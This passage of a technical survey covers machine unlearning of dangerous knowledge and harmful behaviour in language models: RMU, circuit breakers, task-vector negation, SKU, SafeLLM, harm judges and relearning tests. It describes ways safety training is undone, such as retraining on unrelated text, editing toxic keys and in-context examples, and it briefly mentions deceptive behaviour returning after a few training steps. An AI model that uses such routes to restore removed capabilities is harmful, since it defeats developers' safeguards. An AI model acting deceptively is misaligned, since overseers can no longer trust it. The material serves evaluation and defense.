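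The forget set contained biology papers and documents about hacking, with no prompts or responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, the researchers calculated the loss at layer 7 and changed only that layer and the two before it. The table compares RMU with their adaptation of Yao and colleagues' method. Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests, and the conversation test has a maximum score of 10.

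| Zephyr 7B | Dangerous biology | Dangerous computing | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

Results with RMU were similar on two larger models. The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because Yao and colleagues designed it for questions and answers and this one used document passages cut to 200 characters.

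RMU also removed harmless knowledge close to the target. Zephyr's score fell from 52% to 26% on a virology test and from 65% to 45% on computer security, though only from 68% to 63% on college biology. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which did little to separate harmless knowledge in these fields from harmful knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them. The researchers wanted the retain set to differ clearly from the forget set, so that the model wouldn't relearn what RMU had removed. The usual advice to fill the retain set with texts similar to the forget set may therefore not suit RMU.

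*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing the whole hidden state, regardless of which features carry the dangerous content. Harmless knowledge may share some of the disturbed features, so the paper proposes changing only selected ones.

### Circuit breakers: turning hidden states at right angles

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers have no fixed target. Training only has to turn the hidden states of harmful text until they are at right angles to the reference model's states for the same text. The loss uses cosine similarity, which is zero for vectors at right angles:

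$$L_{\text{fgt}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{ref}}, h_\theta)\big)$$

If the original state is (3, 4), then (−4, 3) satisfies the condition, because their dot product is $3 \times (-4) + 4 \times 3 = 0$. The maximum with zero stops training from pushing the states further apart once they are at right angles. The retain loss is the distance between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text, much as in RMU.

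This loss has no target length to tune. Training with an RMU-style loss failed to converge on Llama 3 8B. On Mistral 7B, the RMU-style loss gave a lower average attack success rate than circuit breakers (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower conversation score (7.1 against 7.5).

An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers for the forget set. Llama 3 already refused many such requests, and a request that it refuses may not produce the harmful states that training should change. The researchers therefore removed the requests from some of Llama 3's training examples and kept only the harmful answers. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or about 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

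On plain harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.8% to 4.9% for Mistral and from 12.4% to 1.2% for Llama, while conversation scores fell by less than 0.1. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

A model with circuit breakers often begins a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text. Zou and colleagues suggest turning the hidden states towards a refusal, or towards the token that ends a response, but leave this to future work. They did test a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states during generation and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects harm. On the original models, the better of two probes reduced the rate of harmful answers to 12.5% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama. A probe alone isn't unlearning, since it leaves the model unchanged, but the researchers point out that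 a developer could combine one with circuit breakers. Users would then see a refusal instead of gibberish.

### Subtracting what a harmful copy has learned

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, make a model less toxic by first making a copy of it more toxic. The copy trains on toxic text in the ordinary way. The difference between its weights and the original weights is called a task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original model:

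$$\tau = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda \tau$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ for the copy's weights. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the subtraction, and the developer can try several values without retraining.

For a single training step, subtracting the task vector is the same as gradient ascent. If the copy takes one step of size $\eta$ on the harmful text's loss $L$, then $\tau = -\eta \nabla L$. Subtracting it with $\lambda = 1$ gives $\theta_0 + \eta \nabla L$, which is one step of ascent. The methods differ over many steps because the copy's loss can't fall below zero. Its steps tend to shrink as it learns the harmful text, which limits the size of the task vector, while gradient ascent has no such limit.

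In GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, subtraction reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 points of the original. Gradient ascent also reduced toxicity, but it made the model unacceptably worse on ordinary text, according to the researchers. Training on non-toxic text was worse than subtraction on both measures, and subtracting a random vector had little effect.

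A task vector contains everything the copy learned, including things unrelated to toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction couldn't remove toxicity from Llama 2 7B without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with those of seven models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and novels. It removes the shared components from the toxic vector and subtracts only the rest from the model, which reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

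### Selective knowledge negation

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* keeps the subtraction but trains the harmful copy differently. Its method, selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), has two stages. In the first, the copy trains with three losses:

1. The first is the ordinary prediction loss on the negative pairs, $\sum_{(x, y) \in F} L(x, y; \theta)$, which teaches the copy to give the harmful responses.
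2. The second pairs each harmful prompt with a set $Y_x$ of harmful responses to other prompts. The loss for one prompt is $\frac{1}{|Y_x|} \sum_{r \in Y_x} L(x, r; \theta)$, and it makes the harmful material more varied.
3. The third compares the copy's predictions on ordinary prompts with the original model's, using KL divergence.

The second stage calculates $\tau$ and subtracts it in full, with $\lambda = 1$.

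The paper's explanation of the third loss is doubtful. It says the loss pushes the copy's ordinary answers away from the original model's, so that subtracting the copy's changes reverses the effect. But for small changes, KL divergence grows about equally in either direction, so a change that damages ordinary answers should damage them about as much when reversed. The printed formulas contain an extra minus sign and would instead keep the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's. That version makes more sense, because a change with little effect on ordinary answers should still have little effect when reversed.

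The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the ordinary prompts from TruthfulQA. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge of harm. Lower perplexity and higher similarity are better.

| Training | Harmful rate, forget set | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Perplexity, ordinary answers | Similarity, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 55% | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Harmless data only | 52% | 51% | 15.8 | −0.85 |
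| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | Over 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Ascent with mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | Over 1,000 | −2.00 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 | −1.21 |
| SKU without the second loss | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 | −1.15 |
| SKU without the third loss | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 | −1.29 |

SKU removed about as much harm as gradient ascent and left ordinary answers readable. Its harmful rates on OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 13B were also 3% on the forget set and 4% on unseen prompts. Most of the gain over a plain task vector came from the mixed-up harmful responses. This suggests that a copy of the model trained only on the recorded pairs learns too narrow a range of harm, so subtracting it doesn't remove much.

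The results for ordinary answers are less impressive. The paper's text describes SKU's perplexity on Llama 2 7B as better than the original model's, but its figures show that it got worse, rising from 19.8 to 24.9. The similarity score also fell a lot, but it did so even after training on harmless data, so further training of any kind probably causes part of the drop.

### Finding the responsible parts and editing them

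A more targeted approach is to locate the parts of the network that produce harmful text and change only those. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), which is unrelated to the circuit breakers method, divided GPT-2 Small into 158 components and learned which connections between them to cut. The aim was to make toxic forum comments unlikely while preserving performance on ordinary web text.

Such edits don't always work on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adapted an earlier edit that had made GPT-2 Medium less toxic. The adapted edit lowered toxicity by no more than two percentage points in any of the four small models tested besides the main one. The paper also warns that an edited model can score as non-toxic by just repeating "the".

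Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, apply the idea to larger chat models. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which adds a weighted sum of stored vectors, $\sum_j m_j v_j$, to the hidden state. The weights $m_j$ depend on the text so far. SafeLLM uses these blocks to trace harmful words:

1. Sample a response and score how harmful it is, using both an external classifier and the model's own judgement.
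2. If the score is above a threshold, estimate how much the stored vectors promote each token $w$ of the response. The contribution of one vector is $(m_j v_j) \cdot e_w$, where $e_w$ is the vector that represents the token. Select the token with the highest score.
3. Switch off the feed-forward block of each layer in turn, and find the layer where this lowers the token's probability most.
4. Edit the output weights $W$ of that layer's block. The full method repeats this for several influential layers.

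The edit $\Delta$ should change the block's output for harmful inputs $K_s$ to a new value $V$, and leave its output for ordinary inputs $K_c$ almost unchanged. A formula gives the answer directly, without gradient steps:

$$\Delta = (V - W K_s)\, K_s^\top \left(K_s K_s^\top + \lambda K_c K_c^\top\right)^{-1}$$

If the harmful and ordinary inputs are at right angles, the edit makes the full intended change to the harmful output and none to the ordinary one. If the inputs are identical and $\lambda = 1$, it makes half the intended change to both. A precise edit is therefore possible only if the model already represents harmful and ordinary text differently.

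Li, Wu and colleagues tested SafeLLM on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-J 6B. On plain harmful questions from the training set, SafeLLM reduced the rate of harmful responses from between 5% and 37% to zero, as did DPO and ordinary safety training. The methods differed more on disguised questions from a separate test set, where attacks succeeded 6% to 8% of the time after SafeLLM and 15% to 25% after DPO. The loss that combines NPO with training on refusals did about as well as SafeLLM, at around 7%, and slightly better on Llama. They nevertheless describe SafeLLM as consistently the best.

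The limit on how much ordinary outputs may change needs careful tuning. On Vicuna, a limit of 0.1 left attack success at 18.4%, and a limit of 0.2 reduced it to 3.1%. Raising the limit to 0.5 reduced it only to 1.3% but lowered the score for general answers from 68.8 to 45.8.

The published examples show how far the probability of a harmful phrase fell (from 0.35 to about six in a billion for one about counterfeiting), but they don't clearly show what the model wrote instead. The paper also calls the forgetting irreversible without testing whether retraining could restore the behaviour. Like other methods that target particular tokens, SafeLLM is better suited to removing a recipe for poison than an insult made of individually harmless words.

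### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

A method that removes dangerous knowledge may do little about abusive language. Atil and colleagues compared a loss for each on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B. Their loss for dangerous knowledge is a variant of RMU that controls only the direction of the hidden states and ignores their length:

$$L_{\text{fgt}} = \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(h_\theta(x, i), u)\big)$$

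It also adjusts the retain weight automatically during training.

For toxicity, they first trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to separate toxic from harmless text by the hidden state of the last token. Each classifier's weights form a vector $w_\ell$ that points in the toxic direction at layer $\ell$. The forgetting loss then makes the hidden states of toxic text, $h_\theta^\ell$, perpendicular to these directions:

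$$L_{\text{fgt}} = \sum_{\ell} \big(h_\theta^\ell(x) \cdot w_\ell\big)^2$$

The sum covers nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. The researchers used several layers because the toxic direction in Llama changed with depth, and the directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. (DPO can reduce toxic output while leaving toxic directions largely in place.) The forget set consisted of toxic sentences and the retain set of Wikipedia text. The researchers tested the models on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and judged the outputs with their own classifier.

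Toxicity fell by 2% to 3% with the loss for dangerous knowledge and by 6% to 24% with the toxicity loss, but the paper doesn't specify whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points. A combined score for low toxicity and general knowledge rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama, but only by 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models.

Part of the toxicity loss's advantage over RMU may come from acting on more layers, since RMU normally acts on just one. In a separate test on Llama, the toxicity loss had almost no effect at one or two layers and generally worked better with three or more. A fairer comparison would use both losses on the same layers. Layers may also differ less in how they encode toxicity in other models. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) found that GPT-2 encodes toxicity similarly across its layers, and that editing the higher layers reduced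 toxicity while preserving perplexity.

A developer whose forget set mixes insults with dangerous instructions should therefore measure unlearning separately for each. RMU and circuit breakers are reasonable choices for the instructions, since both have sharply reduced harmful answers to unseen requests. For insults, a loss that acts at several depths is a better starting point, but the developer should compare it with an output-level loss before choosing it, because its gains were small on three of the four models.

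### Comparison with output-level losses

| Method | Data needed | Computing cost | Reply to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with training on corrections | Corrected triples and a retain set | Training through the whole model | Usually a readable refusal |
| RMU | Harmful and ordinary text, without prompts | A few hundred batches, changing three layers | Often gibberish |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful responses, with or without prompts, and a retain set | 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one GPU | Often the start of an answer, then meaningless text |
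| Task-vector negation | Harmful text | One ordinary training run and a subtraction | Ordinary text, with no set answer |
| SKU | Negative pairs and ordinary prompts | A training run with three losses and a subtraction | Mostly readable text, with no set answer |
| SafeLLM | Harmful prompts, ordinary text and a harm classifier | Tracing for each harmful response, then a direct calculation | Not clearly reported |

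The data required is usually a better reason to choose one of these methods than computing time, since gradient ascent on a small model also takes only minutes. None of the methods that change hidden states or weights needs corrected responses. RMU doesn't need prompts either, so it suits a developer who has a collection of dangerous documents but no record of a chatbot repeating them.

The drawback is that training doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the harmful response. For a public chatbot, a developer who already has prompts paired with both bad and corrected responses will usually do better with a loss on the model's outputs that uses both responses. Circuit breakers are most useful on a model that already refuses well. If the retain set includes refusals, the model still refuses most harmful requests in readable sentences, and the circuit breakers matter mainly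 when a refusal fails.

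## Testing whether the behaviour is gone

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may have lost the behaviour. It may also still give such answers rarely, under other prompts, or after a little more training. No single test separates these cases, so a developer needs several. This order puts the cheapest first:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful rate on forget-set prompts | Training changed the answers it aimed at | Whether new requests still draw harmful answers |
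| 2. Harmful rate on unseen prompts | The effect spreads to similar requests | Rare harmful answers, and kinds of harm not in the test |
| 3. Share of replies that are blank, garbled or irrelevant | The model still answers people | Whether the answers are good |
| 4. Many samples per prompt | Harmful answers are rare on each prompt | Other prompts |
| 5. Over-refusal and ability tests | The abilities in those tests survived | Changes that nobody thought to test |
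| 6. Search for unexpected differences | No common change on the chosen prompts | Rare changes, and prompts outside the search |
| 7. Relearning test with a comparison model | That kind of training doesn't bring the behaviour back unusually fast | Other kinds of training |

### Judges and their errors

The first two tests need sampled answers. A high loss on the recorded responses isn't enough, since OPT-1.3B kept producing insults after its loss had passed 60. If the rate of harmful answers is much lower on the forget set than on unseen prompts, the model has mostly learned to avoid the recorded examples.

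A program usually labels the answers, and these programs make systematic errors. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, compared nearly 20 of them on more than 3,500 prompt–response pairs. They call a response harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the prompt, and would be of use to someone with a harmful aim. Each harmful prompt comes with four harmful responses and eight others:

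- three safe responses (a refusal, a warning and a redirection)
- three irrelevant responses, which are harmful answers to other prompts
- a repetition of the prompt
- an empty promise, such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide.

For each prompt, a judge gets half credit if it rates all four harmful responses above all three safe ones, and no credit otherwise. The half credit rises to three quarters if the lowest-rated harmful response also ties with the highest-rated irrelevant or useless one, and to full credit if the harmful response is rated higher. One mistake can therefore reduce a judge's credit for a prompt to zero, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a quarter of its labels are wrong. Each of the last three columns shows how well the judges ranked harmful responses above one kind of harmless response.

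| Judge | Overall | Refusals | Irrelevant responses | Empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the StrongReject instructions | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o with the JailbreakBench instructions | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.506 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.436 | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.299 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.392 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.331 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.005 | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.230 |
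| Word overlap with a known harmful answer (ROUGE) | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.976 |

Under the JailbreakBench instructions, the judge should count empty promises as safe, but GPT-4o still gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some classifiers made the opposite error. Llama Guard gave an average of only 0.082 to harmful answers presented as educational examples of what not to do.

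The measure that scored best is an old one that counts how many words of a known harmful answer recur in the new one. An empty promise contains few of those words, so it scores low. But the measure only ranks responses. A developer who wants to know what share of responses are harmful also needs a cut-off, which the benchmark doesn't test. Word overlap would also miss an insult that shares no words with the recorded one, and such insults are a common failure of unlearning.

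The irrelevant responses in *HarmMetric Eval* are also unlike those of most unlearned models. The benchmark counts burglary instructions as a harmless reply to the hair question, but a developer would want to know if a model gave them. The models that Yao and colleagues trained with random answers were more likely to reply with a harmless, unrelated remark.

Both kinds of error affect unlearned models. A model with circuit breakers may begin "Sure, here is" and then lapse into gibberish, which a judge may count as harmful, while a blank reply counts as safe. It is better to label replies separately as harmful, safe, irrelevant, and blank or garbled. For example, a model that gives two harmful answers and 198 refusals has a harmful rate of 1%. A model that gives two harmful answers, 48 refusals and 150 blank replies has the same rate, but only the first model is fit for use.

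False alarms also inflate a low harmful rate. If a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a model with a true harmful rate of $p$ will appear to have a rate of

$$s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

The PKU-SafeRLHF classifier flags 94% of harmful answers ($s = 0.94$) and 7.7% of harmless ones ($f = 0.077$). If 1% of a model's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag 8.6% of all its answers. In a sample of 200, it would flag about 17, and only about two of those would be harmful. People should therefore read every flagged answer, along with a random sample of the rest to look for harmful answers the classifier missed.

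### How much 200 prompts can show

Suppose a perfect judge finds two harmful answers to 200 prompts, a rate of 1%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of prompts. It gives −0.4% to 2.4%, and a negative rate is impossible. The formula works badly when there are only a few harmful answers. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

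$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For two harmful answers in 200, it runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The true rate could easily be three times the measured one.

Finding no harmful answers is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that answers harmfully 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 200 prompts. Two hundred prompts are also too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 prompts.

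These figures assume one answer per prompt. That is enough to estimate the average rate, but it understates how many prompts can draw a harmful answer. If a prompt draws one with probability $q$, the chance of seeing at least one in $k$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

Suppose two models are each tested on 200 prompts. Model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer on two of the prompts and never on the others. The table shows the average number of prompts that would draw at least one harmful answer.

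| Samples per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 2 |
| 100 | 127 | 2 |

With one sample per prompt, the two models look the same. But a user of Model A who keeps retrying will probably get a harmful answer whichever prompt they use, while Model B needs fixing on two prompts. This test will also usually miss rarer failures. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a test with one answer to each of 200 prompts has a 98% chance of finding none, but a chatbot that gives a million such answers a day would give about 100 harmful ones.

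Many evaluations also make the model choose its most likely token at every step. The model then gives the same answer each time it sees a prompt, so an insult with a probability of 30% may never appear. A developer should sample with the settings that users will get. More samples don't replace more prompts, however, because ten answers to each of 200 prompts provide little information about requests unlike those 200. The confidence interval should still reflect the number of prompts.

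### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

Ability tests and over-refusal tests cover only the faults their designers had in mind. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search for differences without a list of what to look for:

1. Group a large collection of prompts by topic, and have the original and the changed model answer the same prompts.
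2. Give a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give another language model that description and a new answer, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores how well the answer fits each side of the description.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested.
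5. Summarise the descriptions that survive.

The researchers checked the method by giving a model 36 different personalities through its instructions. The search found the right personality in every run. They then applied the search to three changed models, using prompts about personality and values, prompts from TruthfulQA, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings for testing social bias. The table gives the average number of descriptions that remained.

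| Change to the model | Personality, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Such a search can reveal changes that other tests miss. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change in the edited model, but the search showed that the model drifted into Belarusian and Albanian politics when asked about other things. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

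The unlearned model was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On BOLD, it more often left blanks, repeated the prompt, gave people the wrong profession, or gave a vague reply. These faults appeared even in answers about people and things unconnected with the books. Pope and colleagues call the effect mild. Even for the clearest difference, the scores correctly ranked a random pair of answers, one from each model, only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

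The researchers tested only one model that had unlearned knowledge, and none that had unlearned insults or harmful advice. The method examines typical single answers, so it can miss faults that are rare or appear only in long conversations. Still, it costs about nine cents per description, or $18 for all 200 in one row of the table. A developer should add prompts close to the forget set, where earlier studies found the most damage.

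Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, look for side effects inside the model. They run ordinary text through the original and the changed model and learn a set of features that describe the internal states of both. A language model then names the features that have become weaker or stronger. After RMU had suppressed dangerous knowledge in three models, the method predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which subjects on a general knowledge test the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random guesses. Running the test would give the same information, so the method is more useful for subjects that no benchmark covers, but its accuracy is harder to check there.

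### Toxic directions that remain after DPO

A model can pass every test described so far and still contain what it needs to produce the harmful text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, checked whether this was true of GPT-2 Medium after DPO had made it less toxic. Their experiment concerns behaviour rather than knowledge.

They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal states, which gave them a toxic direction. Then they searched the feed-forward blocks for stored vectors $v_j$ that point the same way. The weight $m_j$ on each stored vector depends on the dot product of the incoming hidden state $h$ with a second vector, the key $k_j$. Some of the stored vectors made swear words and insults more likely when their weights were high.

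DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors had hardly changed, and the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of every group of parameters was above 0.99. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden states so that they no longer activated the toxic vectors.

Suppose, for example, that a toxic vector $v_j$ has the key (1, 0). A hidden state of (2, 1) gives a dot product of 2, so the block adds a lot of toxicity. If training shifts the state to (0.2, 1), the dot product falls to 0.2 and the block adds very little, though $v_j$ hasn't changed. Lengthening the key to (10, 0) brings the dot product back to 2.

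Lee and colleagues confirmed that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them. When they lengthened the keys of just seven of these vectors, with no further training, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, later found this account incomplete. In four original models, the study set the activity of only the toxic vectors to its post-DPO level, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward blocks. About half of these shifts increased toxicity, but the other half reduced it by more. The study still supports the finding that DPO leaves the toxic material in place, because the stored vectors before and after training again had a similarity of 0.99.

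Both groups suggest that DPO's comparison with the reference model keeps the changes to the weights small. A forgetting loss that does less to keep the model close to the original could change the weights more, but neither group tested one.

### Relearning tests for knowledge

A relearning test trains the model on the lost material, which can also teach it that material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model answers those correctly, the information must still have been in its weights.

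Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal requires

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

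Deeb and Roger applied RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. They retrained the unlearned and original models in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining by the original model's. For facts from pre-training, this ratio was at least 88% with every method. Removing the retain loss often made no difference, so the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain why unlearning failed.

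The result was different for invented birthdays, which the researchers taught the model just before unlearning. Retraining then recovered less than 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. Tests on recently taught facts, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is on knowledge from pre-training.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) retrained Zephyr 7B on text unrelated to the test questions. The table shows its accuracy on dangerous biology questions, which was 64.4% before unlearning.

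| Method | After unlearning | After ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO towards refusals | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten examples are too few to teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have been there throughout. RMU left the least trace in the model's internal states but was the easiest to undo. Neither unlearning method was clearly more durable than ordinary refusal training with DPO.

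It is less clear which harmless data undo unlearning. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), examples in the same format as the forgotten ones bring the content back even if they are about other people, while examples about the same people in a different format do not. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that direct training restored a memorised secret in one to three steps, but 50 steps of unrelated training did not. A developer who trains a model further after unlearning should therefore repeat the harmful-rate test, even if the new data are harmless.

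A model may relearn little because its general abilities have collapsed, as *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found for some of the 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B it retrained. The model's answers to ordinary questions therefore need checking first. A model with intact general abilities can also pass the retraining test while still containing the information. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on some facts may not uncover others if each is hidden in a different place in the model.

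### Relearning tests for behaviour

Deeb and Roger's design doesn't suit insults and harmful advice, because these don't divide into independent facts. Any capable model can learn to insult people from a few examples, whether or not it did so before, so the test needs a comparison model that receives the same retraining.

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. They trained one version of each model on only 1,000 safe responses, and the other on 1,000 harmful responses followed by the same safe ones. They then gave both versions the same harmful training. The table shows the rate of harmful answers to 320 HarmBench requests, averaged over three runs.

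| Model | Earlier training | Before harmful training | After 200 examples | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Safe only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| | Harmful, then safe | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B | Safe only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| | Harmful, then safe | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B | Safe only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| | Harmful, then safe | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

Before the harmful training, no behavioural test of this size could have distinguished the versions. Afterwards, the models that had previously been harmful produced harmful outputs sooner than the others, most clearly at 4 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the difference after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs.

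But the safe-only models, which had never trained on the harmful examples, relapsed too. About three quarters of the jump from 0% to 44.8% also occurred in a safe-only model. Without that comparison, the whole jump would have looked like the return of a hidden behaviour. Pre-training had still exposed the safe-only models to harmful text, so they are not free of the behaviour either, and a developer will rarely have a model that is. Developers can instead give the same retraining to models from several unlearning methods and compare how fast they relapse.

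The study used ordinary training on safe responses, without a forgetting loss. The closest behavioural evidence on unlearning itself is Tang and Khanna's work on deception, where ten training steps brought back most of the deceptive behaviour.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation for such relapses. They argue that new training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a large one. If $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ the loss of fit to it, then roughly

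$$|D_{\text{pre-training}}| \, \Delta_{\text{pre-training}} = |D_{\text{safety}}| \, \Delta_{\text{safety}}$$

With 10,000 times more pre-training data than safety data, the model would lose its fit to the safety data 10,000 times as fast. The derivation treats all the data as one combined set and ignores the order of training, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. In the accompanying experiments, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster under harmful training, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

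### Whether hiding the behaviour is enough

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that most gradient-based methods only suppress outputs, and that none reliably matches a model retrained without the forget set. How much this matters depends on who can change the weights.

Suppression is arguably enough for a chatbot behind an interface, because users can send prompts but can't retrain the model, and the company can watch for failures and replace the model when it finds them. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard to reach may be enough for safety, but they prefer removal because resistance to adversarial prompts is difficult to measure and researchers have often overestimated it. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that an attacker can sometimes restore forgotten knowledge by putting examples in the prompt. Suppression behind an interface is therefore acceptable only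 if it also survives disguised requests and prompts that contain harmful examples. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model loses part of the protection of the interface, even if it never releases the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer can't recall it. Łucki and colleagues test unlearned models under this assumption, partly because capable open models have become common. Their results and Deeb and Roger's are a strong reason not to rely on current unlearning methods to remove dangerous knowledge. An attacker who knows no biology can recover that knowledge by retraining the model on unrelated text.

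The same failure matters less for insults, because someone who retrains a model on insults already has them, and could also teach insults to a model that had never produced any. The developer of an open model can reasonably use unlearning to remove rude or careless answers and protect ordinary users, as long as the developer doesn't publicly describe this as protection against people who retrain the model.
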